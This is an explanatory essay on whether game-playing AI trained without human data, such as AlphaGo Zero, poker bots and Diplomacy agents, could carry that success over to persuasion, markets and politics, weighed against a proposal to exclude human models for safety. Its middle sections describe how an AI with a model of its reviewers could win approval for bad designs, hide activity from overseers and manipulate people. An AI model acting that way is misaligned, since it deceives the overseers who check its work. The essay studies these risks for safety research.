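# Does winning at games without human data carry over to persuasion, markets and politics?

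## What is being compared, and why human data matters

A computer program can recognize a win in chess by checking whether a king is attacked with no legal escape. Persuasion has no such test, because the only way to find out whether a speech changed somebody's mind is to ask people or watch what they do.

The difference is relevant to training without human data, a method that has produced some of AI's best-known results. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew on centuries of human chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo also learned from people, training on millions of positions from human Go games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), it started from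 the rules with random moves, learned after each game what had led to a win, and then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

It is much less clear whether a system could also win arguments, trade shares or swing elections without having learned about people. This matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build capable AI that knows little about people and is therefore worse at manipulating them.

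### Terms

A *rule-decided game*, such as chess, is a game whose rules alone settle who has won, so a computer can score it without asking anyone. In a *response-decided domain*, such as sales, success consists of what people believe, choose or do. A program can win at chess by checkmating a copy of itself, but if it talks a copy of itself into buying a car, it has not sold anybody a car. The LessWrong post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* makes a similar point about testing, saying that we probably learn nothing about superhuman persuasion from a contest over which AI can persuade the other first.

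*Self-play* is training in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. It works best in a *two-player zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each throw equally likely. The *minimax guarantee* is that an equilibrium strategy in a balanced two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

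Now suppose the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against the way the others actually play. Here, that is throwing paper every time, which averages 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point a round. The equilibrium strategy still averages zero. *Exploitability* is how much an opponent trained specially against a strategy can win from it. It is 1/4 of a point a round for the rock-heavy strategy, zero for the equilibrium strategy, and a full point for always throwing paper, once the other side notices. So knowledge of how people play can help even in a game where nobody needs it to avoid losing, as knowing this opponent's habit adds the extra quarter of a point here.

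A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works only if others follow it too. Copies of one system can settle on a convention among themselves, but nothing in that process ensures that it matches the one people use.

*Human data* are records of what people have done, said or chosen that developers use to train a system, such as transcripts of sales calls. An *imitation policy* is a strategy trained to copy recorded human choices, such as a network that picks the Go move an expert would probably play. A *human model* is any part of a system, built in or learned, that predicts how people think or act. Even a single line of code that assumes buyers prefer lower prices is a crude human model. *Human-data exclusion* means deliberately withholding human data from a system's training to keep it from forming a human model, as when a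 developer leaves out all human text and video. AlphaGo Zero doesn't quite count, because DeepMind left out human games to make a better Go player, not to prevent the program from forming a human model.

### Three questions that run together

A task can resemble chess in some respects but not others. People who argue about whether success in games carries over tend to ask whether a task is "like chess", which combines three questions.

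A learning system needs an objective function, a number to increase. When the rules of a game decide the result, that number can be simple. AlphaZero's was plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. When people decide the result, developers usually have to use something countable in place of the response they want. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. He said Tay learned that racist insults engaged them best, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Engagement was easy for a computer to count, but the count measured what people did, which was a poor guide to what Microsoft wanted.

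Winning at chess doesn't depend on other people's cooperation or predictable mistakes. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players bargain over alliances and then write their moves in secret. Its rules decide the winner as clearly as those of chess do, by counting territory, but a player whom nobody will help is in serious trouble. Traders who hope to beat the market often depend on mistakes, since they need someone on the other side of the trade to have got the price wrong.

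Whether self-play carries over from games depends partly on whether a computer can simulate the other side's behaviour easily and correctly. Self-play needs an enormous number of games, and a copy of the system is an opponent that is easy to supply and always equally matched. The roboticist Chelsea Finn pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the celebrated results had all come from games, which a computer can simulate without error. Physical tasks can also be hard to simulate. Finn's own simulations gave a robot arm the basic physics, but not enough detail about touching surfaces for it to screw on a bottle cap. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, but the loop took a few hours for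 AlphaZero and over two decades for the cars, because errors on real roads have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar hard limits wherever learning requires experiments on people or organisations.

In 2018, Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, suggested to Quanta Magazine that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. Such conversations are very easy to generate, but they teach a system about people only to the extent that the simulated partner behaves like a person. The obvious way to get such a partner is to train it on human text, which a developer who has ruled out human data can't do.

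| Case | Who decides the result? | Does winning need cooperation or predictable mistakes? | Can a computer simulate the other side cheaply and correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules | No | Yes; a copy will do |
| Poker (two players) | Rules | No, though mistakes raise the winnings | Yes; a copy will do |
| Diplomacy | Rules | Yes, cooperation | The moves, yes; human negotiators, no |
| A market | Mixed: accounts show the profit, but other people's trades make the price | Yes, often mistakes | In part |
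| A sales talk | People | Yes, the buyer's agreement | No |
| An election | People | Yes, the support of many voters | No |

"A copy will do" needs explaining, because AlphaZero's copies of itself play nothing like people. In chess that hardly matters, since a move that holds up against the strongest reply also holds up against weaker ones. The difference between a copy and a person starts to matter when winning depends on what particular people will accept or where they tend to go wrong. All of these placements are provisional, the market row most of all, and the evidence on each case will test them.

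### A proposal to build AI that knows little about people

The safety proposal comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Much research on making AGI safe tries to teach it what people want from their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more effort on designs without human models, without calling for an end to this research. They considered such designs neglected, especially in practical engineering.

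Their main reason concerns checking. Suppose that an AGI designs a transit system for a new city, and human reviewers look over the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transit and nothing about reviewers, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also has a model of what reviewers approve, it can satisfy the reviewers directly, and their approval tells them less. In symbols, the reviewers care about

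P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good).

In a hypothetical example, one in ten of a system's designs is good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, so half of the designs they pass are good. If the system is better at pleasing reviewers and they pass 60% of its bad designs, only about 14% of the designs they pass are good. But the pass rate rises from 18% to 63%, so the more misleading system appears to be better at design.

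Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits, and compare it to a student studying past exam papers instead of the material. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because developers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again are also slowly selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval every time it produces an answer.

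They also worry about bugs. An error in a system whose knowledge is unrelated to human preferences will probably do less targeted harm. In their toy example, the sign of the objective is flipped, so the system pursues the opposite of what its designers meant. They would rather this happened to a system that solves puzzles than to one whose objective is tied to what people care about. Later that year, a coding error at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward for a language model that was learning from human ratings, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to rate lowest. A system that accurately encodes human values also gives outsiders something to threaten when they want to extort concessions from it.

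Manipulation is the part of the bug argument most relevant to persuasion and politics. A system that hides its activity or persuades its overseers has to anticipate what they will overlook and how they will respond, and a good psychological model makes that much easier. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small change to a system that predicts people well could produce one that exploits them.

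Kumar and Garrabrant give two further reasons, both based on the more speculative idea that a detailed enough model of a person might share important properties with a person. The model might be capable of suffering, in which case running it carelessly would be wrong in itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". The model might also contain parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

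Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to get useful work out of such a system. Somebody has to turn vague human wishes into precise tasks that make no reference to people, and explicit specifications nearly always leave out something people care about. Even with a system that could prove any theorem or manufacture with atomic precision, it would be unclear how to get to a good future. The tasks also contain information about people, since a transit system is designed for passengers and even an abstract puzzle reflects whoever set it. Human models may also make systems perform better, in which case developers who do without them will fall behind those who don't. Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not meant to be decisive, but they conclude that designers should decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all. Garrabrant has since debated with the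 AI safety researcher Rohin Shah how much safety a developer gives up by leaving humans out of the system's knowledge.

Excluding human data from training works as a safety measure only if the system can become useful without that data and stays bad at handling people. Success in games suggests that a system can become useful this way, but it is disputed whether that success is also a reason to doubt that the system would stay bad at handling people.

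### Two opposed inferences

One argument is that AlphaZero needed no human games, so an AI's ignorance of people would not protect us from it. The argument starts from a point in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Garrabrant worked. Anyone who expected a Go program to stall near human level, because it would have no humans left to learn from, would have been wrong within about a day of self-play. Yudkowsky concludes that human ability will not limit AGI. Extending this to people requires another premise, that human behaviour is one more pattern in the world and a strong enough learner will work it out, much as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered what Go players had spent centuries learning.

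David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, has founded a company on a similar idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing breakthroughs. By April 2026, investors had put in $1.1 billion, although the company had no established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Silver likens human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that runs out. In remarks to WIRED, quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he says that a superintelligence should discover new forms of government and economics by itself. So far, the investment is evidence of little more than confidence. Getting a population to accept a new form of government, unlike designing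 one, also depends on how people respond.

The opposed inference runs: games are special, so ignorance of people is a real limit. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," Domingos told Quanta Magazine. AlphaGo Zero could rediscover Go because everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules. No list of rules implies how a Polish pensioner will take a tax proposal, and more computing power can't extract information that the training never contained. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold a more general view, which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises: the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. (They want agents to learn from their own experience instead of from human records, so their view gives only partial comfort to anyone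 who hopes that a system will stay ignorant.)

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games mislead, but for a different reason. They argue that machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real tasks depend on calculating fast. Narayanan's slides on the same argument contrast the computational limits that matter in chess with intrinsic limits in writing and limits of knowledge in medical research. The two also argue that some outcomes are so random that trained people already perform close to the best possible level. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

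A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says these predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert humans did. This is strong evidence against any general claim that humans are already about as persuasive as it is possible to be. It is weaker evidence against the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because the study measured policy views and charitable donations, and they had already excluded charity tests on the ground that people often give voluntarily. The study provides very little evidence either way about learning without human data, since today's conversational AI learns from vast amounts of human writing.

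Both inferences go further than the claims that inspired them. Yudkowsky's passage on Go is about ceilings on performance and leaves open what a system could do without information about people. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that there is little room above human performance, which would hold even for a system that had read everything. For human-data exclusion, the important disagreement is over how a system without human data could still learn about people. It might reason from general principles, pick up enough from the tasks people set it, or learn by dealing with people once it is in use. If all of these routes are slow or easy to close, Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would provide real protection. If any of them is quick, a developer could accept the full loss of usefulness and still end up with a system that learns to manipulate people.

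## Chess, Go and poker: winning without human games

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network that evaluates Go positions with a search that looks ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop that starts with random network parameters and in which the network and the search improve each other.

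1. The network takes in a position and puts out a probability *p* for every possible move, along with a value *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions found beyond that move so far. U is a bonus that grows with the network's *p* for the move and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. The share of visits that each move ends up with gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than *p*.
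3. The program plays a whole game against itself, drawing the moves for both sides from π.
4. The rules settle who won. Each position in the game gets a result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
5. An update changes the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network predicted the result, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search. The third discourages large parameters. Suppose the network gave a move 10%, the search gave it 60%, and the network valued the position at 0.2, but the player to move went on to win. The update pushes the 10% towards 60% and the 0.2 towards 1, and the improved network then guides the next search. The only information about Go in this loop is the rules, which the program uses to work out the position after each simulated move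 and to score the finished game.

The run that produced the 100–0 result took three days and 4.9 million games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had the same basic design but also used human games and hand-chosen features, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Much of this strength comes from searching ahead through possible moves. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. At the lower rating, it would have been weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

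Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human expert games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but the self-play program was beating it within a day. Leaving out human games therefore didn't weaken AlphaGo Zero's play, but did make it somewhat worse at predicting people, which is the combination that Kumar and Garrabrant hope for. AlphaGo Zero still rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, because those sequences are good. A program that finds good moves can predict experts fairly well, but it is much less able to predict their mistakes.

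*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same loop to chess, shogi and Go. The chess version of AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, according to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025). It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise, after four hours, though that figure is a little misleading because the training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Chess programmers complained that a fixed minute per move and a small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, under conditions closer to a tournament, AlphaZero won 155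 games and lost 6.

### Poker without psychology

In poker, Fortune (2019) wrote, deception, luck and human psychology can matter as much as intellect. But a good deal of bluffing is arithmetic. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player makes a last bet of $100, with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling makes money on average if more than a third of such bets are bluffs and loses money if fewer are. If exactly a third are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent. The player can work out this ratio without knowing anything about the opponent's psychology.

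The hard part is finding the right frequencies for a whole game at once. What a bet is worth depends on which hands the opponent would call with, and this in turn depends on how often the bettor bluffs. Poker programs solve this with *regret minimization*. A player's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned, over all rounds so far, than what the player actually did:

R(a) = Σ [payoff of a − payoff of the action played].

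Suppose a player throws scissors against rock and loses a point. Rock would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Paper would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round the player picks each throw with probability proportional to its positive regret, so paper has a probability of 2/3 and rock 1/3. The opponent, a copy of the player, does the same, and each keeps adjusting to the other. Their average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, and in a two-player zero-sum game this forces their average strategies towards an equilibrium. The version for poker, counterfactual regret minimization, keeps a separate set of regrets for every situation a player can distinguish, based on their own cards and the betting so far.

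Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus on this method for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four professionals. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, about three times the rate professionals consider good (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Libratus did use a little human data, the sizes of the professionals' bets. Its precomputed strategy covered only certain bet sizes, so each night it worked out better replies to the uncovered sizes that the professionals had used most. This filled gaps in its own strategy without any theory of what the professionals were thinking.

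Stratego has far more hidden information than poker, since each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained by self-play with an added term that keeps the two copies from cycling through the same counter-strategies. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against experienced players online, which put it among the site's top three but not clearly above the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota and colleagues, 2025) reports a program far stronger than any person, trained for a few thousand dollars, so hidden information alone is evidently no obstacle to self-play.

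### The minimax guarantee

The proof that an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average is short. Write u(a, b) for the average winnings of strategy a against strategy b, and let e be an equilibrium strategy in a balanced two-player zero-sum game. (Chess and poker become balanced if the players take turns at moving or acting first.)

- Two players who both use e break even, so u(e, e) = 0.
- At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so an opponent who changes from e to any other strategy b wins no more than zero.
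- One side's gain is the other's loss, so u(e, b) ≥ 0 for every b.

No step uses any fact about b, so the inequality holds for any opponent, strong or weak, human or program.

The guarantee is only against losing, and trying to win more carries a risk. Always playing paper gains an average of 1/4 of a point a round against the rock-heavy opponent but loses a full point a round to one who has switched to scissors. A player choosing between these two possibilities should play paper only if they are more than 80% sure they face the rock-heavy opponent, since at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 × 1). Human data, such as records of how people usually throw, is one way to become that sure.

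Libratus won a lot of money at poker without records of human games. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw does equally well against an opponent who throws at random, so a player using this equilibrium strategy gains nothing on average. In poker and chess, however, many moves lose value against sound play, and a program close to equilibrium gains from these mistakes without having to predict them.

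### Six players at the table

The guarantee covers two-player poker and a two-player variant of Diplomacy, but it doesn't hold for games with three or more players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails at the same moment, and if one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them a point. Everybody choosing at random is an equilibrium, and so is everybody always showing heads. If one player chooses at random while the other two always show heads, the random player is the odd one out half the time and pays two points, for an average loss of one point a round. All three are following an equilibrium strategy and nobody is colluding, but the random player loses because the other two share a convention that the random player doesn't follow.

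Six-player poker could in principle go wrong in this way. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (July 2019) that games with several players raise fundamental additional problems. Their program, Pluribus, learned by playing copies of itself and then searched ahead during each hand. In one experiment, it played 10,000 hands against thirteen professionals, who took turns filling the other five seats and had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a statistical correction for luck, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Facebook, which developed the program with Carnegie Mellon, put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The estimate is a little under two standard errors above zero, so it is good evidence that Pluribus was the better player, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.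 Scientific American's *Humans Fold* noted that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus.

Carnegie Mellon University reports that in another experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, two of the most successful tournament players, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The program won again, by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This is weaker evidence than the games against five humans, because the five copies shared whatever conventions they had developed in self-play and the human didn't.

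Pluribus won at six-player poker with no guarantee that it would. Brown and Sandholm defend their approach largely by its results: they gave up trying to compute an equilibrium, asked only whether the program beat strong players, and found that it did. Their search also allows for opponents who change style later in the hand, so its choices depend less on any one guess about them. The other common explanation is that poker's rules forbid players to team up and most players fold early, so a typical large pot ends as a contest between two people. This would make six-player poker close enough to a series of two-player games for a method designed for two players to work. That explanation seems right to me, but it would give little reason to expect the method to work in a game where players need allies.

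### Weak spots that self-play leaves

The minimax guarantee holds only for exact equilibrium strategies, and nobody has computed one for Go. A trained network is an approximation, so it may have serious weaknesses even if it beats every human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go mainly by self-play. They held KataGo's network fixed and trained an attacking program on games against it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it loses to human amateurs.

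The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, while slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Copies of KataGo rarely played this way against each other, so training did little to correct the error. The attack also worked on other self-play Go programs, and a strong amateur on the research team learned to win with it unaided.

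*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: adding hand-made examples of the trap to KataGo's training, alternating between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and building a Go program on a different type of network. Some helped against the known attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on the hand-made examples, and most games against the other two.

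The attackers didn't need human data either. They found a best response to one opponent by playing it an enormous number of times, and that opponent never learned from its defeats. People are harder to practise on because they get tired, remember being tricked and can't play millions of games.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players have long evened up a contest by having the stronger side start without a piece, which they call giving odds. If a program starts without a knight, every move loses against perfect play, so the minimax guarantee doesn't help it. To win, it has to find the moves most likely to make its particular opponent go wrong.

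Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, to play at odds, for example starting without a knight. They found that searching for longer could make the engine play worse. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, explains why in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). A deep search finds the refutation of every trap, so the engine rates every move as hopeless and chooses the one that would hold out longest against a strong engine. With a shallower search, it still rates a trap as worth trying, and a human may well fall into it.

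Joshi measured the effect with a queen missing, against a fixed opponent, and tested a remedy called search-contempt:

| Positions searched per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43 | 36.76 |
| 800 | 35.25 | 57.81 |
| 20,000 | 25.40 | 81.73 |

Search-contempt examines the program's own moves as deeply as it can but stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. If that number is ten, and six visits went to a tempting capture and four to the only good defence, the search from then on has the opponent capture 60% of the time, even after finding that the capture loses. A trap that wins (+1) against the capture and loses (−1) against the defence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Ordinary search would shift its visits to the defence, and the score would fall towards −1. The remedy is a crude human model that needs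 no human data, because its fallible opponent is the program itself with less search.

The networks behind the odds programs do use human data. According to the developers' posts in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the team trains them on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela plays a piece down against a "human-like" network. The team began with existing policies that imitate human players, such as Maia. Because the odds network always has the handicap, it learns strong play for that side and human play for the other.

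Leela's results improved sharply after this change. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary Leela network at knight odds, with six wins, two losses and two draws. That December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played a specialised network and won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Two short matches against different people are weak evidence, but *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an even more lopsided unofficial match, in which the specialised network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two losses and two draws.

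In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, the programs now beat some of the best players in the world. Fabiano Caruana, then the world number two, lost to the knight-odds program by 8.5–0.5. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 with Leela missing a rook. But when Leela gave up its queen for a knight, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won a $300 prize with a score of 20–14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). No other player managed even a tied score at the same speed.

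More thinking time helps the humans a great deal. Joel Benjamin won a slow match at knight odds with two wins, one loss and five draws, according to the score quoted in Blass (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games at rook odds against players from club strength to international master. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating there was 2,321, compared with 2,909 in blitz games against members of the world's top 50. In each of its losses in Jerusalem, the opponent's accuracy score was at least 97%. The program relied on its opponents' mistakes, and people make fewer of them with an hour and a half on the clock.

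It is less clear whether these are specifically human mistakes. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* argues that they are, pointing to Leela's choice of odd pawn structures that people have little experience with. Kaufman disagrees that such play works only on humans. He argues that a side that is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. The project's model of human play also turned out to be slightly wrong. The knight-odds program did best against human-like engines at about 15,000 positions per move, but it seemed to do better against real people at 30,000.

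It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the human games. The specialised networks practised playing a piece down, and did so against opponents who err as people do. A developer with no human games could still provide that practice by using weakened copies of the program as opponents. If a network trained that way did nearly as well against grandmasters, excluding human data would be poor protection against a system that sets traps for people, at least in a game whose rules it knows.

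## Diplomacy: one method, two results

A chess program never needs its opponent's help, but players in the seven-player game of Diplomacy usually need allies. The game also has a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which removes that need. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA on both versions by self-play, without human games. It beat top humans in the two-player version, but in the seven-player game it got less than an equal share of the points when it played among agents that had learned from people. Both versions have the same map, orders and winning condition, so the comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as the subject offers.

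### Orders and supports

The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. In the full game, each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each. Players who capture centres can build more units, and whoever holds 18 centres wins. On each turn the players secretly write an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water.

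Support matters because all units are equally strong. One army can't push another out of a province by itself, but it can if a second unit supports the move. The supporting unit may belong to any player, and its order has to exactly match the move it supports.

Suppose Austria has an army in Tyrolia, and Germany and Italy each have one next door, in Munich and Venice. If Germany orders its army into Tyrolia and Italy orders its army to support that move, the Austrian army has to leave. The attack works equally well if Italy moves and Germany supports. But if both attack, all three armies stay where they are, and if both support, nobody attacks. Italy's support for a move from Munich to Tyrolia also does nothing if Germany sends that army to Bohemia instead.

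Normally the players talk beforehand and agree on who attacks. DORA plays the "no-press" form, which forbids conversation, so players have to work out each other's intentions from their moves.

Many games end in a draw. The researchers then score each player by the square of their supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares:

score of player i = Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ².

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 1/7 each, or 14.3%. That is the baseline for the seven-player results, and the baseline for two players is 50%.

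### How DORA learns

DORA's training resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but Diplomacy has far more possible moves than Go. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with 17 units can choose from roughly 26¹⁷, or 10²⁴, combinations. DORA has two neural networks, one that proposes orders and one that estimates how well each player is doing. On every turn of a training game with two players, it goes through these steps:

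1. The proposal network samples 250 combinations of orders for each player, and DORA keeps up to 50 that the network rates as most likely.
2. DORA treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one of these combinations. The value network estimates the payoffs by judging the positions that would result. DORA then finds an approximate equilibrium by minimizing regret, as the poker programs do.
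3. DORA looks for good orders that the proposal network missed. It takes combinations that are already doing well, picks a spot on the map and changes the orders of the units around it. If the best of up to 1,000 such variations is enough of an improvement, DORA adds it to the list and computes the equilibrium again.
4. The players draw their orders from the equilibrium, with some random exploration. An update then moves the proposal network towards the equilibrium, and the value network towards the estimated value of the position one turn later.

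The third step exists because overlooking a single combination can ruin a position. In one game against a human, an earlier version of the agent treated its army next to Austria's supply centres as safe. Only two of Austria's more than four million legal combinations of orders would drive the army out and cut off its escape to the east, but human players quickly spotted them. The finished DORA also finds the right reply, and it learned to do so without seeing any human games.

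### Two players: a clear win

Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players from the website webdiplomacy.net to play DORA in the France-against-Austria version of the game. Five accepted, including the site's top-ranked player of this version, and they could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. Over 26 games DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA picks its orders at random from its equilibrium, so after each turn the researchers compared the value of the orders it picked with the average value of those it might have picked, given what the opponent did, and subtracted the difference from DORA's result. Even as France, the harder side, DORA had a corrected score of 66%.

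DORA was still a long way from an exact equilibrium. The researchers trained a copy of its networks to beat the original, which stayed fixed, and the copy won 85.8% of the games. Bakhtin and colleagues don't find this surprising, since an attacker facing an opponent that never adapts doesn't have to keep its own play unpredictable. But none of the five humans had a winning record against DORA, despite the unlimited practice. KataGo, the Go program that lost to a specially trained attacker, also combined superhuman strength with serious weaknesses.

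### Seven players: two strong agents that can't work together

The seven-player training differed slightly. Games last four to five times longer with seven players, so the researchers used a smaller network and added an early stage of training that skipped the search for missed orders. Both changes reduced computation but may have made DORA somewhat weaker.

Its main opponent was SearchBot, an earlier agent that did learn from people. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot takes likely orders from this network and computes an equilibrium for that turn, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards. Its average score in 116 anonymous games against people was 26.6%, almost double an equal share, and it ranked 17th of 901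 players on the site.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from networks that imitate people and then improved through self-play. Each row of the table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
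| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Self-play from a human start | 0.5% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Self-play from a human start | 2.2% |

The games between the two DORA runs are the best evidence that weak play isn't the main problem. The runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Each scored far less than an equal share (14.3%) when it played against six copies of the other. If one had simply learned to play better, it should have scored more than that against copies of the weaker one.

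Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs had settled on incompatible equilibria. In the Tyrolia example, "Germany attacks and Italy supports" and the reverse are both equilibria, since neither player gains by changing their order alone, and self-play can settle on either. Suppose a game depends on ten choices like this and each training run settles them by chance. Six copies from the same run will agree on all ten, but an outsider from another run will agree with them on only five on average, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten. The outsider wastes support on attacks that the others don't make, while the other six help each other.

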